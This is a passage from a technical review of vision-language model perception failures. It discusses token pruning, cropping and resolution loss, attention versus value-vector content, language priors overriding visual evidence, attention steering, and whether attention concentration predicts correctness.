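Accuracy also falls more on benchmarks that require fine detail. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 11.1% of the tokens, Li and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on HR-Bench 8K, which tests small details in very large images, from 68.1 to 59.0.

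### Keeping the rest of the picture

Selecting diverse patches is a simple way to protect weakly attended areas. Coverage methods go further by trying to represent every patch they discard. *Focus-Scan-Refine*, for example, repeatedly adds the patch least similar to those already chosen, which limits how different any discarded patch can be from its nearest kept one. It then merges some of the discarded patches into the added ones.

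Pruning tokens by the similarity between their vectors can still lose text, though. In *FP-Prune*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three methods that all try to preserve varied information. One of them, OTPrune, tries to make the kept tokens match the overall distribution of the full set. With 10% of the tokens kept this way, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell only from 61.0 to 57.6 on GQA, but from 83.9 to 39.1 on TextVQA. DivPrune scored 63.2 on TextVQA, and FP-Prune, which removes the tokens most similar to the rest, scored 69.1.

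Another option is to add a low-resolution view of the whole image, which accounts for the last row of the RefCOCO table above. When Yin and colleagues added such a view to existing pruning methods, the methods' grounding accuracy rose by 9.7 to 20.6 points. The view preserves context better than it preserves fine print. If 64 tokens summarise 576 patches evenly, each token averages nine patches, so a detail that fills one patch contributes only a ninth of the average.

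Several crops can preserve that detail at full resolution. In *Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, a second crop helped on both V* and documents. But extra crops use more tokens, and the program still has to choose the right places. A crop search that follows attention will miss the plate under the parking sign if the plate ranks too low. A full view will include the plate but may leave it too small to read. If the full view is kept alongside the crops, the model may at least detect that there is more text, and a program could then crop that area as well.

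## When the right region is attended but not recognised, is the detail missing or unused?

A model can attend to a sign and still misread it, either because the sign's visual tokens don't hold enough detail to identify the letters or because the language model doesn't use the detail they hold. If the detail is missing, the model needs a better view of the sign, but if it is unused, the model could in principle correct its answer without new visual input.

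Resizing can remove detail from the pixels before the vision encoder runs. Detail that survives resizing can still be lost in encoding, because the encoder has only a token or two for the whole sign.

### Small text and human-marked crops

Zhang and colleagues tested how much target size matters. They grouped the TextVQA questions by how much of the image the human-marked box around the answer's text covers: less than 0.5% (773 small targets), 0.5% to 5% (2,411 medium ones) and 5% or more (1,186 large ones). Each model answered from the whole image alone, then from the whole image plus a crop. The crop was the smallest square containing the box, resized to the model's input resolution.

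| Model | Small | Small, with crop | Medium | Medium, with crop | Large | Large, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.13 | 55.76 | 19.57 | 52.02 | 36.32 | 45.73 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.79 | 69.60 | 30.58 | 61.56 | 45.30 | 53.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.38 | 69.95 | 47.74 | 65.36 | 50.65 | 56.96 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.42 | 70.35 | 65.09 | 75.49 | 68.60 | 71.05 |
| GPT-4o | 65.76 | 75.63 | 72.81 | 81.32 | 69.17 | 71.72 |

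With the crop, LLaVA-1.5 gains 31 points on small text and only 6 on large text. It then scores higher on small text than on large text, so the questions about small text are not harder in themselves. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, reads small text much better than LLaVA-1.5, but the crop still adds 10 points.

Shrinking an image can make small text unreadable. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks an image 3,840 pixels wide to 336, a factor of 11.4, so a sign 40 pixels wide ends up 3.5 pixels wide, a quarter of the width of one patch. If the sign has a five-letter word on it, each letter is less than one pixel wide, so the word is lost, though the sign's colour may survive. A crop 336 pixels wide from the original keeps the sign at 40 pixels, or almost three patches across.

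Zhang and colleagues conclude that small size causes the errors. Their experiment shows that cropping causes the improvement, but cropping does more than enlarge the text. The box surrounds the text that answers the question, so in a photo of a street with five signs, the crop also picks out the right one. It removes the background and gives the target more tokens. Separating these effects requires keeping the region the same and changing only what the model receives from it.

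### Does the crop need new pixels?

In *InCue*, Wu and colleagues cut the same human-marked region from each original V\* image and from the downsampled version that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had already received. They enlarged both crops to the same resolution and added each in turn to the whole image. Both crops raised accuracy considerably, and the one from the original was only 0.5 points ahead, or one question out of 191. Enlarging a downsampled image only interpolates between its pixels, so most of the improvement can't have come from restored detail.

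Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison between crops from the downsampled image and crops from the original in 32 settings, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, three benchmarks of fine detail, and limits of 576 to 2,048 visual tokens. The crop from the downsampled image improved results in every setting, by a median of 9.0 points, and gave a median of 85% of the gain from cropping the original image. On V\*, a crop of the same size from elsewhere in the image added at most 1.6 points.

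This need not contradict the example of the 3.5-pixel sign, because the same number of tokens can represent very different resolutions. A visual token covers 14 by 14 pixels in LLaVA-1.5 and 28 by 28 in Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows the effect on a V\* image of average size, 2,246 by 1,582 pixels.

| Model and input | Reduction in number of pixels | Width of a 40-pixel sign |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 576 tokens | 45 times | 6 pixels |
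| Qwen2.5-VL, 576 tokens | 8 times | 14 pixels |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 2,048 tokens | 2 times | 27 pixels |

A sign 14 pixels wide may still show a short word, so Qwen2.5-VL has much less to recover from the original than LLaVA-1.5 does.

In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of resolution directly. They collected 2,753 cases in which a model answered wrongly from the whole image but correctly once it also received a crop of the human-marked region from the original image. A case counted only if a crop of a random region of the same size didn't correct the answer. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B on questions from V\*, TextVQA and ZoomBench, another benchmark of small details. For each case in which resizing had at least halved the number of pixels, they looked for the smallest intervention that was enough to correct the answer.

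| Intervention | What its success suggests |
|---|---|
| Reuse the region's existing tokens | The tokens held the detail, but the model didn't use it |
| Mask the background, or encode the region again at the same scale | The background interfered |
| Enlarge the pixels the model had already received | The region had too few tokens |
| Supply pixels from the original | Resizing had removed the detail |

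When the first view had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original, enlarging the pixels the model had already received corrected 47% to 73% of the errors, depending on the model and benchmark. Enlarging a random region corrected 1% to 3%. Between 23% and 50% of the errors required new pixels. With a fourfold reduction in pixels, that share fell to between 12% and 23%.

After adjustment for target size, each doubling of the reduction multiplied the odds that an error needed new pixels by 1.5 to 1.6. If 20% of errors need them at a fourfold reduction (odds of 0.25), two more doublings, to a sixteenfold reduction, would raise that to about 38% (odds of about 0.6). Lost pixels probably explain an even larger share of errors at the 45-fold reduction LLaVA-1.5 applies to V\*, though Ge and colleagues didn't test that model or so large a reduction.

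The amount of enlargement also matters. For objects, accuracy improved until the region was 6 to 12 times as wide as in the first view. For text, it stopped improving at about 4 times and fell beyond that. If an error counts as corrected when any of these sizes corrects it, 68% to 94% of the errors at the 17-fold reduction could be corrected without new pixels. A program would still have to choose the right size.

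The clearest evidence comes from tests on images at their original resolution, where no detail is lost to resizing. The two Qwen models scored 79% to 84% on V\* in these tests, and the crop still raised their scores by 11 to 15 points.

### Did the existing tokens hold the answer?

Enlarging a crop can help a model read pixels it already had, because the target then gets more tokens. In a 448 by 448 image with 256 tokens, a target three tokens wide and three high gets 9 of them. If an enlarged crop of the target gets 256 tokens, the target is about 5.3 times as wide as before. The crop contains no new information, but the encoder processes the target at a size closer to that of the objects it usually recognises.

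In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, a person can see that an object is purple in the downsampled image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answers incorrectly when the crop is encoded again at the same scale, but it answers correctly when the same pixels are enlarged eightfold.

Wu and colleagues describe results of this kind as showing that the evidence is already in the model, but the enlarged crop shows only that the evidence was in the pixels. The encoder had to run again on the crop, so its first set of tokens may have lacked the detail.

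In their second control, they copied the visual tokens of the human-marked region and added the copies to the input without running the encoder again. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on Visual Genome, a dataset of annotated photographs, this raised accuracy by 12.1 points. Copying the same number of tokens from the whole image raised it by 2.3 points.

Copies can help by giving the region a larger share of the attention. Suppose the region fills 6 by 6 patches and has 1% of a head's total attention. Spreading copies of its tokens over a 24 by 24 grid adds 16 copies of each. If the copies get the same attention scores as the originals, the region's share becomes

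17 × 0.01 / (0.99 + 17 × 0.01) = 0.15

or 15%, although no token contains anything new. An improvement then means that the tokens already held something useful.

The 12.1-point gain was larger than most. Across 27 settings covering both models and three datasets, the median gain from copying the region's tokens was 2.6 points. On V\*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained less than 5 points at every token limit.

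| Maximum visual tokens | Accuracy without copies | Gain, region | Gain, whole image | Gain, another region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 62.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 1,024 | 70.7 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 2,048 | 68.6 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 16,384 | 79.1 | 3.7 | −1.0 | −2.1 |

The gain is smallest at 576 tokens, as expected if those tokens had lost the most detail, but the difference between 1.0 and 4.7 points is only seven questions. Wu and colleagues also note that concentrating attention on an extremely small target barely helps, mainly at low token limits such as 576. Image size may partly explain the larger gain on Visual Genome, because LLaVA-1.5 shrinks these photographs, which GQA also uses, much less than V\* images.

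Ge and colleagues also find that unused tokens play only a small role. At the 17-fold reduction, using only the existing tokens corrected 4% to 19% of the errors. This range includes tests in which the language model received only the region's tokens. They added just one copy of each token, which raises the region's share of attention much less than filling a grid with copies. Their test may therefore miss some cases that Wu and colleagues' version would catch.

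Both tests may undercount the errors in which the detail was available, because a language model might fail to use information in a token even when it attends to that token strongly. But enlarging the pixels works much better than reusing the tokens, so the more likely explanation for most of these errors is that the tokens lack usable detail. In about half or more of them, that detail was still in the pixels the encoder received.

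*HiDe* proposes background interference as another cause. On V\*, enlarging the whole image did not consistently improve Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3, and it sometimes lowered accuracy on questions about several objects. Masking more of the area outside the marked boxes steadily raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy. Trimming the blank space left by the masking raised it further, while adding more blank space lowered it.

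Masking also reveals where the target is, so some of this gain may come from showing the model where to look. Ge and colleagues controlled for this by leaving a random region visible instead. In their V\* and ZoomBench cases, masking everything except the target corrected 23% to 38% of the errors, compared with 9% to 15% for the random region. Cropping and enlarging the target corrected 65% to 74%. Background interference therefore seems to contribute to errors, but removing it usually isn't enough to correct them.

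The two findings about enlargement are compatible. Enlarging the whole image or only the target gives the target more tokens, but enlarging the whole image also increases the number of background tokens in the same proportion.

### Similar maps, different content

Cropping an image changes both what the model receives and where it can attend. *Beyond Attention Maps* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the relevant region in nearly the same place by using pairs of medical scans of the same patient, one without a contrast agent and one with it. The agent makes many tumours easier to see but doesn't move the anatomy. The dataset covers CT scans of the liver and MRI scans of the brain and breast, with three types of question. The first is whether a lesion is present, and the second is which of three marked regions contains one. The third is whether a liver or breast scan shows one lesion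 or several, or whether a brain scan shows tumour, swelling, both or neither.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B and MedGemma-4B, a medical model, on these questions, and selected cases that a model answered wrongly from the scan without contrast and correctly from the scan with it. They compared the attention maps for the two scans, leaving out the black background. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 to 0.72 for the brain scans and 0.69 to 0.74 for the breast scans.

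These figures show that the maps are similar, but not that they are nearly identical. For example, two maps with weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 and of 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 over the same four patches have a cosine similarity of 0.74, although their brightest patches differ. Comparing maps from two unrelated patients would show how much of the similarity comes from scans having the same general layout.

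The researchers therefore examined the value vectors, which an attention map does not show. While the model answered from one scan, they replaced either the attention weights or the value vectors in all layers with those from the other scan. The table shows the change in accuracy for liver scans, in percentage points.

| Model | Part replaced | Scan without contrast, using the part from the contrast scan | Scan with contrast, using the part from the other scan |
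|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Attention weights | +22.36 | −8.02 |
| Qwen3-VL | Value vectors | +37.55 | −24.89 |
| MedGemma | Attention weights | +34.76 | −12.30 |
| MedGemma | Value vectors | +57.75 | −32.09 |

The value vectors have more effect than the attention weights in both directions, and this is also true for the brain and breast scans. Their effect also doesn't depend on a precise attention map. When the researchers added 50% noise to the weights, the value vectors from the contrast scan still raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on liver scans by 32.07 points, more than the noise-free attention weights did.

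The individual figures are harder to interpret than the comparison. The researchers selected questions the model had got wrong without contrast, so almost any disturbance could only raise accuracy on the scan without contrast and lower it on the contrast scan. The average probability of the correct answer changed much less than accuracy. Using the value vectors from the contrast scan raised it by only 5.46 points in Qwen3-VL, which suggests that the model had been close to choosing the correct answer on many of the questions it got wrong.

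Zhao and colleagues also tested the opposite cases, in which the model was right without contrast and wrong with it, and the value vectors again had the larger effect. The result therefore does not depend on the contrast scan being the better one, but this test has the same selection problem. The two scans also have similar attention maps but different image content, so replacing the maps is bound to change less. Substituting value vectors from another patient's scan would be a useful control.

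The experiment is still good evidence that the content at the attended places can determine the answer. It doesn't show that weights generally matter little, since replacing them raised accuracy by 22 to 35 points.

Much of the missing detail here is absent from the scan itself, because a tumour may hardly show up without the contrast agent. But some of it seems to be present and unused. The researchers trained models on scans without contrast, using the effect of the contrast scan's value vectors to guide the training. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on liver scans rose from 68.50 to 71.29 on patients from the same source as the training data, and from 54.75 to 57.91 on patients from another source. At test time the model had only the scan without contrast, so it must have learned to use that scan better. A simpler method with the same amount of extra training reached 70.01 and 55.33, so extra training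 alone explains part of the gain.

### When noise replaces the crop

Some models learn to write coordinates for their own crops partway through their reasoning, then continue with the enlarged view. A correct answer after cropping doesn't necessarily mean that the crop supplied missing detail.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) by replacing the crop with random noise and, separately, with a crop of the human-marked region. They tested DeepEyes, which learned to crop through reinforcement learning, and CoF-sft, which learned from worked examples. All crops come from the original image. The table shows accuracy on V\*.

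| Model | Maximum tokens for the whole image | Own crop | Noise | Human-marked crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 16,384 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 87.5 |
| CoF-sft | 16,384 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| DeepEyes | 1,024 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 77.5 |
| CoF-sft | 1,024 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 83.8 |

When DeepEyes is given the whole image at high resolution, replacing its crop with noise makes it miss only one more of the 191 V\* questions. On HR-Bench 4K and 8K, it scores slightly higher with noise than with its own crop. Zhao and colleagues noticed that DeepEyes often predicts its answer before cropping and then uses the crop to confirm it. CoF-sft depends more on its crop. With noise, it answers 12 fewer V\* questions correctly, though it still gets most of the benchmark right.

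The high-resolution test doesn't prove that DeepEyes ignores the crop, because if the whole image and the crop both contain the detail, removing either may change nothing, as with two patches that show the same word. The test with 1,024 tokens is more informative because the whole image then has less detail. With noise, DeepEyes still answers only two fewer questions correctly on V\*, although its score drops by 4.0 points on HR-Bench 8K.

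A human-marked crop raises DeepEyes to only 77.5 on V\* with 1,024 tokens. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, ordinary models given such a crop scored 91% to 95% at every resolution. The prompts and scoring differ, but the large gap suggests that DeepEyes leaves much of the crop's detail unused. CoF-sft has a different problem. Its own crops must often miss the relevant detail, because it gains 11 points from the human-marked crop.

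Zhao and colleagues blame the training. These models were trained with the whole image and the crop at the same resolution, so the crop added no detail and training did little to make them rely on it. The researchers trained another model on whole images at a resolution low enough to change its answer, but took the crops from the originals. Replacing the crop changed accuracy on V\* by 3.2 points with ordinary training and by 11.0 points with the new training. The model's accuracy with its own crops also rose from 72.3 to 78.0 with the new training.

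A cropping model's score is therefore weak evidence of whether its crops help, unless someone has also tested the model with the crop removed or replaced. ViCrop's gains more likely come from the crop, because the comparison uses the same model with and without it, with no further training. Even there, the crop may help by enlarging pixels the model already had.

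## Why can a model attend to the evidence and still answer against it?

Missing detail explains many wrong answers, but a model can also answer incorrectly when the evidence is large, sharp and in the area it attends to. For example, leading models from 2025 almost always answered "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged mammal had. A model may encode the correct information from the image and still give the usual answer. It may also recognise what is in the picture but lack the fact needed to answer the question.

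### Wrong answers with attention in the right place

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared attention when models answered correctly and when they answered incorrectly. They used four tasks that involve reading text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics, with human-drawn boxes from VisCoT marking the evidence. For each layer of six models from the LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 families, they measured the average attention per token inside and outside the boxes.

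In the deeper layers, evidence tokens received more attention than other visual tokens, whether the answer was right or wrong. The paper calls this "seeing but not believing" and concludes that models often perceive the evidence even when they answer incorrectly.

The word "perceive" is too strong, because a model that finds a line of small print but can't read it would also attend to the print more than to its surroundings. The ViCrop paper reported almost the same pattern on TextVQA and drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that the models find the text but have trouble perceiving its details. Attention alone can't show which conclusion is right. Like ViCrop's figures, the averages also don't show whether attention was on the evidence in every wrong answer.

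The paper's examples have the same ambiguity. In one, the model refuses to answer although the evidence is in the picture. The model was prompted to refuse if the image contains no relevant evidence, so it might well also refuse if it found the text but couldn't read it. In another, the model wrongly connects "logitech" with "nano receiver", which Liu and colleagues attribute to the two terms often appearing together in training data. This language prior may have overridden text the model could read, but a model can also rely on a prior when it can't read the text.

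### Darkening the rest of the image

Liu and colleagues use these attention maps to highlight the evidence, in a method they call visual evidence augmentation.

1. The program runs the model on 100 TextVQA questions with marked evidence and keeps the 10% of layers with the best patch-level AUROC. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are layers 14, 15, 17 and 19. Their average AUROC is 0.92, compared with 0.84 for all layers.
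2. For a new question, it averages the attention maps of the chosen layers.
3. If a patch has more than ten times the attention of every neighbour, the program replaces its value with the neighbours' average.
4. It blurs the map to avoid sharp edges between patches.
5. It multiplies each pixel of the image by 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is the blurred attention score on a scale from 0 to 1.
6. The model answers the question from the new image.

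A pixel with a brightness of 200 stays at 200 if e is 1, but drops to 140 if e is 0.4 and to 100 if e is 0. The background therefore gets darker but doesn't disappear.

The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Source of the attention map | Original image | Highlighted image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Same model | 73.4 | 78.4 |
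| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Same model | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Same model | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Same model | 69.3 | 75.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 83.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 82.9 |

The average gain is 5.67 points. Half of the models used attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B because extracting their own took too much memory, so their gains can't show that they had found the evidence themselves. The four models that used their own maps still gained 5.5 points on average, so the overall result doesn't depend on the borrowed maps.

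The change of prompt is a bigger problem. The model receives the highlighted image with an added instruction to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. In tasks where the answer is usually printed in the image, this instruction could increase exact matches by itself. Liu and colleagues tested a prompt with an instruction to focus on the most relevant evidence, and it changed the scores by less than one point, but that prompt didn't include the instruction to use words from the picture. Giving the model the new prompt with the original image would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the highlighting.

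The quality of the map seems to matter. In a separate test, removing the blurring lowered exact match from 73.4 to 68.3, and removing the choice of layers lowered it to 71.0. If the prompt stayed the same in these runs, it can't explain the differences.

Highlighting adds no pixels or visual tokens, so when it corrects an answer, the original pixels must have contained enough detail. But the original visual tokens may not have held the answer in a usable form, because the encoder runs again on the darkened image, as it does with enlarged crops.

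### Counting the legs of altered animals

Researchers can test the role of expectations more directly by changing an image so that it contradicts what the model has learned. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also altered logos, flags, chess sets, game boards and optical illusions, and drew grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions about the images, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

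| Images | Example of a change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | A fifth leg on a puma | 2.12% |
| Game boards | One row too many | 2.26% |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 6.13% |
| Flags | A missing star | 9.25% |
| Patterned grids | One circle missing from a cell | 22.44% |
| Chess sets | A missing knight | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | Two circles that really do differ in size | 50.87% |

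Across the seven groups, accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers matched the answer the researchers had predicted from the usual version. For the animals, 94.14% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. Image resolution made little difference, so a lack of pixels is probably not the main cause of the errors.

All five models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. This shows that they have learned the usual numbers, but not that they can count, because they could have answered from memory. Some of their errors on the altered images, such as those on the lines of a Go board, may therefore come from poor counting. The errors on animals are better evidence that expectation affects the answers, because there are few legs to count and the wrong answers are nearly all the same.

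The familiar subject seems to trigger the expected answer. When Vo and colleagues removed the background or surrounding context from the images, average accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of expected answers fell to 35.12%. Printing the subject's name above the image lowered accuracy to 12.56%. Telling the models to rely only on the image raised accuracy by just 1.87 points.

A model can form such an expectation from the rest of the picture as well as from language. The researchers invented the patterned grids, so the models couldn't have learned those specific patterns in training, yet 56.02% of the wrong answers for the grids matched the surrounding pattern.

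### Does the leg count reach the language model?

Vo and colleagues looked for where the information gets lost in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, which combines a SigLIP encoder with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. They averaged the model's vectors at each of three stages and trained linear probes on those averages to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. They did the same for drawings of four or five rectangles. Random guessing would score 50%.

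| Stage | Legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the connector | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answer | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The full model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, although the probe could usually tell the two groups apart even at the last layer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge. The last-layer result suggests that the evidence is still there but has too little effect on the answer.

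However, a probe trained on labelled images, 5,598 in this case, can find information that the model has no way of using. The image generator made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones, so if the four-legged examples were unedited, the probe may have partly detected traces of the editing. The rectangles avoid this problem, and the probes still work almost perfectly on them. But the model's accuracy on the rectangles is only 65.52%, so it uses count information poorly even when no familiar animal suggests an answer. The prior therefore probably explains only part of the failure on animals.

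The result also comes from one small model, and the same test can't be run on the internals of the five commercial models. The paper's appendix reports that models can attend to the correct region and still answer wrongly.

### How an expectation can outweigh the image

A toy example shows how the model could encode five legs and still answer "four". The model scores each possible answer before it picks a word. Suppose each score is the sum of a contribution from the language prior and one from the image.

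| Contribution | "Four" | "Five" |
|---|---|---|
| Language prior | 5 | 1 |
| Image | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |

The image favours "five" by 3 points, but the prior favours "four" by 4, so "four" leads by 1. If these are the only two answers, softmax gives "four" a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The attention map could still be bright on all five legs, because it doesn't show the prior's contribution.

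Suppose attention to the legs rises by 15% and the image's contribution rises in proportion. The image's lead for "five" grows from 3 to 3.45, which is still less than the prior's lead of 4, so the answer stays the same. If the prior's lead had been 3.2, the same increase would have changed the answer. Real models don't separate the two contributions so neatly, since every layer mixes information from the image with what the model learned in training. But the example explains why a moderate change in attention mainly affects close decisions.

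Weakening the prior doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Vo and colleagues cropped the mammal images to the lower half, which left less of the animal to suggest the usual answer. LLaVA-OneVision then answered "four" for 78.30% of the five-legged animals, down from 99.43%, but its accuracy over all the images fell from 49.71% to 41.95%.

A larger language model may make the problem worse. Among the Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models, the larger versions gave the expected answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. This fits the idea that larger models learn stronger priors, but they may also differ from the smaller ones in other ways.

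### Recognising something without recalling the fact

Some questions require a fact that isn't in the image. A model may attend to a moth and recognise it, but still give the wrong answer about where the species lives. The image doesn't contain the answer, so this error isn't a case of a prior overriding visual evidence.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) separates the two failures named in its title by asking the model several questions about the same image.

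1. They ask whether the insect is a pale tussock moth, then repeat the question with three incorrect names. The model passes only if it answers "yes" to the correct name and "no" to the other three.
2. They ask the original question, "What area is this insect native to?"
3. If the answer is wrong, they ask again with the name of the moth in the question.

If the model passes the first test but answers correctly only when given the name, it has apparently stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it using the image alone. If it still answers wrongly when given the name, it apparently hasn't stored the fact.

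Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B answered two sets of questions, one about plants and animals and the other about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The table gives the range across the four models, as a percentage of all questions.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the recognition test | 6.4% to 26.4% | 9.2% to 22.7% |
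| Recalls the fact only with the name | 13.0% to 21.3% | 14.4% to 21.0% |
| Doesn't recall the fact even with the name | 50.7% to 63.8% | 36.8% to 37.7% |

Most of the errors therefore occur after the model has passed the recognition test. These shares don't apply to visual questions in general, because the questions in these datasets were chosen to be about facts that aren't visible in the image. The researchers also removed every question that any of the models could answer from a blank white image, so the remaining questions are harder.

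The recognition test is also fairly easy. The incorrect names come from randomly chosen things of the same broad type, so a model could reject another insect without being able to identify the moth precisely. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass while representing the subject too coarsely to answer the factual question. Giving the model the name then provides the missing identification as well as a cue for recall, so some errors that look like failed recall may be failures of recognition.

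Earlier research offers an explanation for genuine recall failures. The language model may identify the subject of an image only in its later layers, too late for the processing that retrieves facts about it, whereas a name in the question is available from the first layer. Having the model name the subject before it answers should therefore help correct such an error. If the model doesn't know the fact at all, it needs an outside source, and cropping the image or changing the attention won't help.

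### Steering attention towards the evidence

When the image shows the correct answer and that answer scores only slightly below another, more attention to that part of the image might be enough to correct the response. Wu and colleagues use this idea in InCue, their proposed method for changing a model's attention without adding a crop.

1. The program encodes the image once, takes the product of the attention and entropy-gradient maps, and finds the half-size window with the highest total.
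2. It multiplies the scores inside this window by four and rescales the map to sum to 1. This is the target.
3. It adjusts the vectors of the visual tokens slightly, so that the model's attention overlaps more with the target. The model's own parameters don't change.
4. It recomputes the maps and the target, repeats the adjustment for six steps in all, and then reads the answer.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on V\*, attention inside the human-marked boxes rose by 9.5% at native resolution, 14.7% with 2,048 visual tokens and 15.1% with 576. These increases are relative, so a 15.1% increase would raise a 2.4% share of the attention on the image to about 2.8%. Accuracy rose by 3.1 to 5.2 points within the six steps.

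The gain in accuracy depends on the target's location. When Wu and colleagues gave the method the true box as its target, accuracy with 576 tokens rose from 61.3 to about 66, but when they shuffled the positions in that target, it stayed between 60.7 and 61.8. The corrected model also depends on very few tokens. After steering, they replaced the tokens that overlapped the true boxes, an average of four out of 576, with the mean of the other tokens, and accuracy fell from 64.4 to 37.7. Replacing the same number of tokens elsewhere made no difference.

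InCue adjusts visual tokens, which changes their value vectors as well as their keys, so it doesn't test attention alone. A separate experiment left the tokens unchanged and raised only the attention scores of those in the true region. This improved accuracy on V\* by 2.6 to 6.3 points, depending on the token limit. Too little attention to the evidence therefore causes some of the errors.

Misdirected attention doesn't cause most of the model's wrong answers. With 1,024 tokens, steering attention towards the true box raised accuracy from 70.7% to 77.0%, so the model still got 23% of the questions wrong. Wu and colleagues also tried adjusting the visual tokens only to make the model more certain of its answer. With 576 tokens, this lowered the average entropy from 0.53 to 0.24 but didn't change accuracy.

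### When more attention doesn't change the answer

Wu and colleagues use examples from V\* to describe three kinds of failure. In the first, the target is extremely small and its tokens have already lost the necessary detail.

In the second, they attribute the error to a language prior. The model defaults to red for a fire hydrant, for instance, or white for a tablecloth, and more attention to the object doesn't correct the answer. These examples don't prove that the model had encoded the true colour, though. If the tokens represented the hydrant's shape well but its colour poorly, the model would probably still answer red.

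In the third case, the model starts with a confident wrong answer. Steering raises the correct answer's score, in one example by 2.09 relative to the strongest wrong option, but six steps aren't enough to close the gap. The toy example gives the same result when the prior has a large lead.

InCue's gains are concentrated in close decisions. With 2,048 tokens, it raised accuracy on V\* by 5.2 points overall, but by 12.5 points on the third of questions where the model's top two options had the closest scores. That third accounts for eight of the ten additional correct answers.

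Steering can also turn right answers into wrong ones. With the same settings for every question and a limit of 2,048 tokens, it corrected 65 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers across three benchmarks but made 30 correct ones wrong. Forcing more attention onto InCue's target without adjusting the visual tokens is riskier. Wu and colleagues tried twelve versions of this on V\* with 576 tokens. Only four improved on the original model, and the strongest interventions lowered accuracy by up to 22.5 points.

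## Does a concentrated attention map mean the answer is more likely to be right?

People often trust an answer more when the attention map has one small bright area than when attention is scattered. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) measured how concentrated the maps were in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and checked whether answers with more concentrated maps were more often correct.

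### Two measures of concentration

For each layer, the program averages the attention weights over all heads and answer tokens, then rescales the weights on the image to sum to 1. The spatial entropy of the resulting map is

H = −Σ mⱼ log mⱼ

where mⱼ is the rescaled weight of patch j. Attention spread evenly over N patches has an entropy of log N, so in LLaVA-1.5 the entropy runs from 0 for a single patch to 6.36 for all 576.

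The other measure is the number of separate bright areas. The program keeps the brightest patches that together hold 30% of the attention and counts the groups they form, treating patches as connected if they share an edge. The table compares two 16-patch maps, for which the highest possible entropy is 2.77.

| | Sharp map | Diffuse map |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest patches | 0.70 and 0.16, side by side | 0.12, 0.12 and 0.11, all apart |
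| Every other patch | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Spatial entropy | 1.19 | 2.70 |
| Separate areas | 1 | 3 |

Neither measure depends on what the patches show. If the bright pair in the sharp map moved from a sign to the sky, the entropy would still be 1.19 and there would still be one area. The rescaling also removes the image's total attention, so the map of an image that receives 20% of the model's attention can have the same entropy as the map of one that receives 1%.

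### Almost no correlation with correct answers

The main test used 3,090 items: 1,000 POPE questions, 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended questions. Correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of areas and −0.012 with entropy. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with entropy runs from −0.047 to 0.024, and even a correlation of −0.047 would explain only about 0.2% of the variation in correctness.

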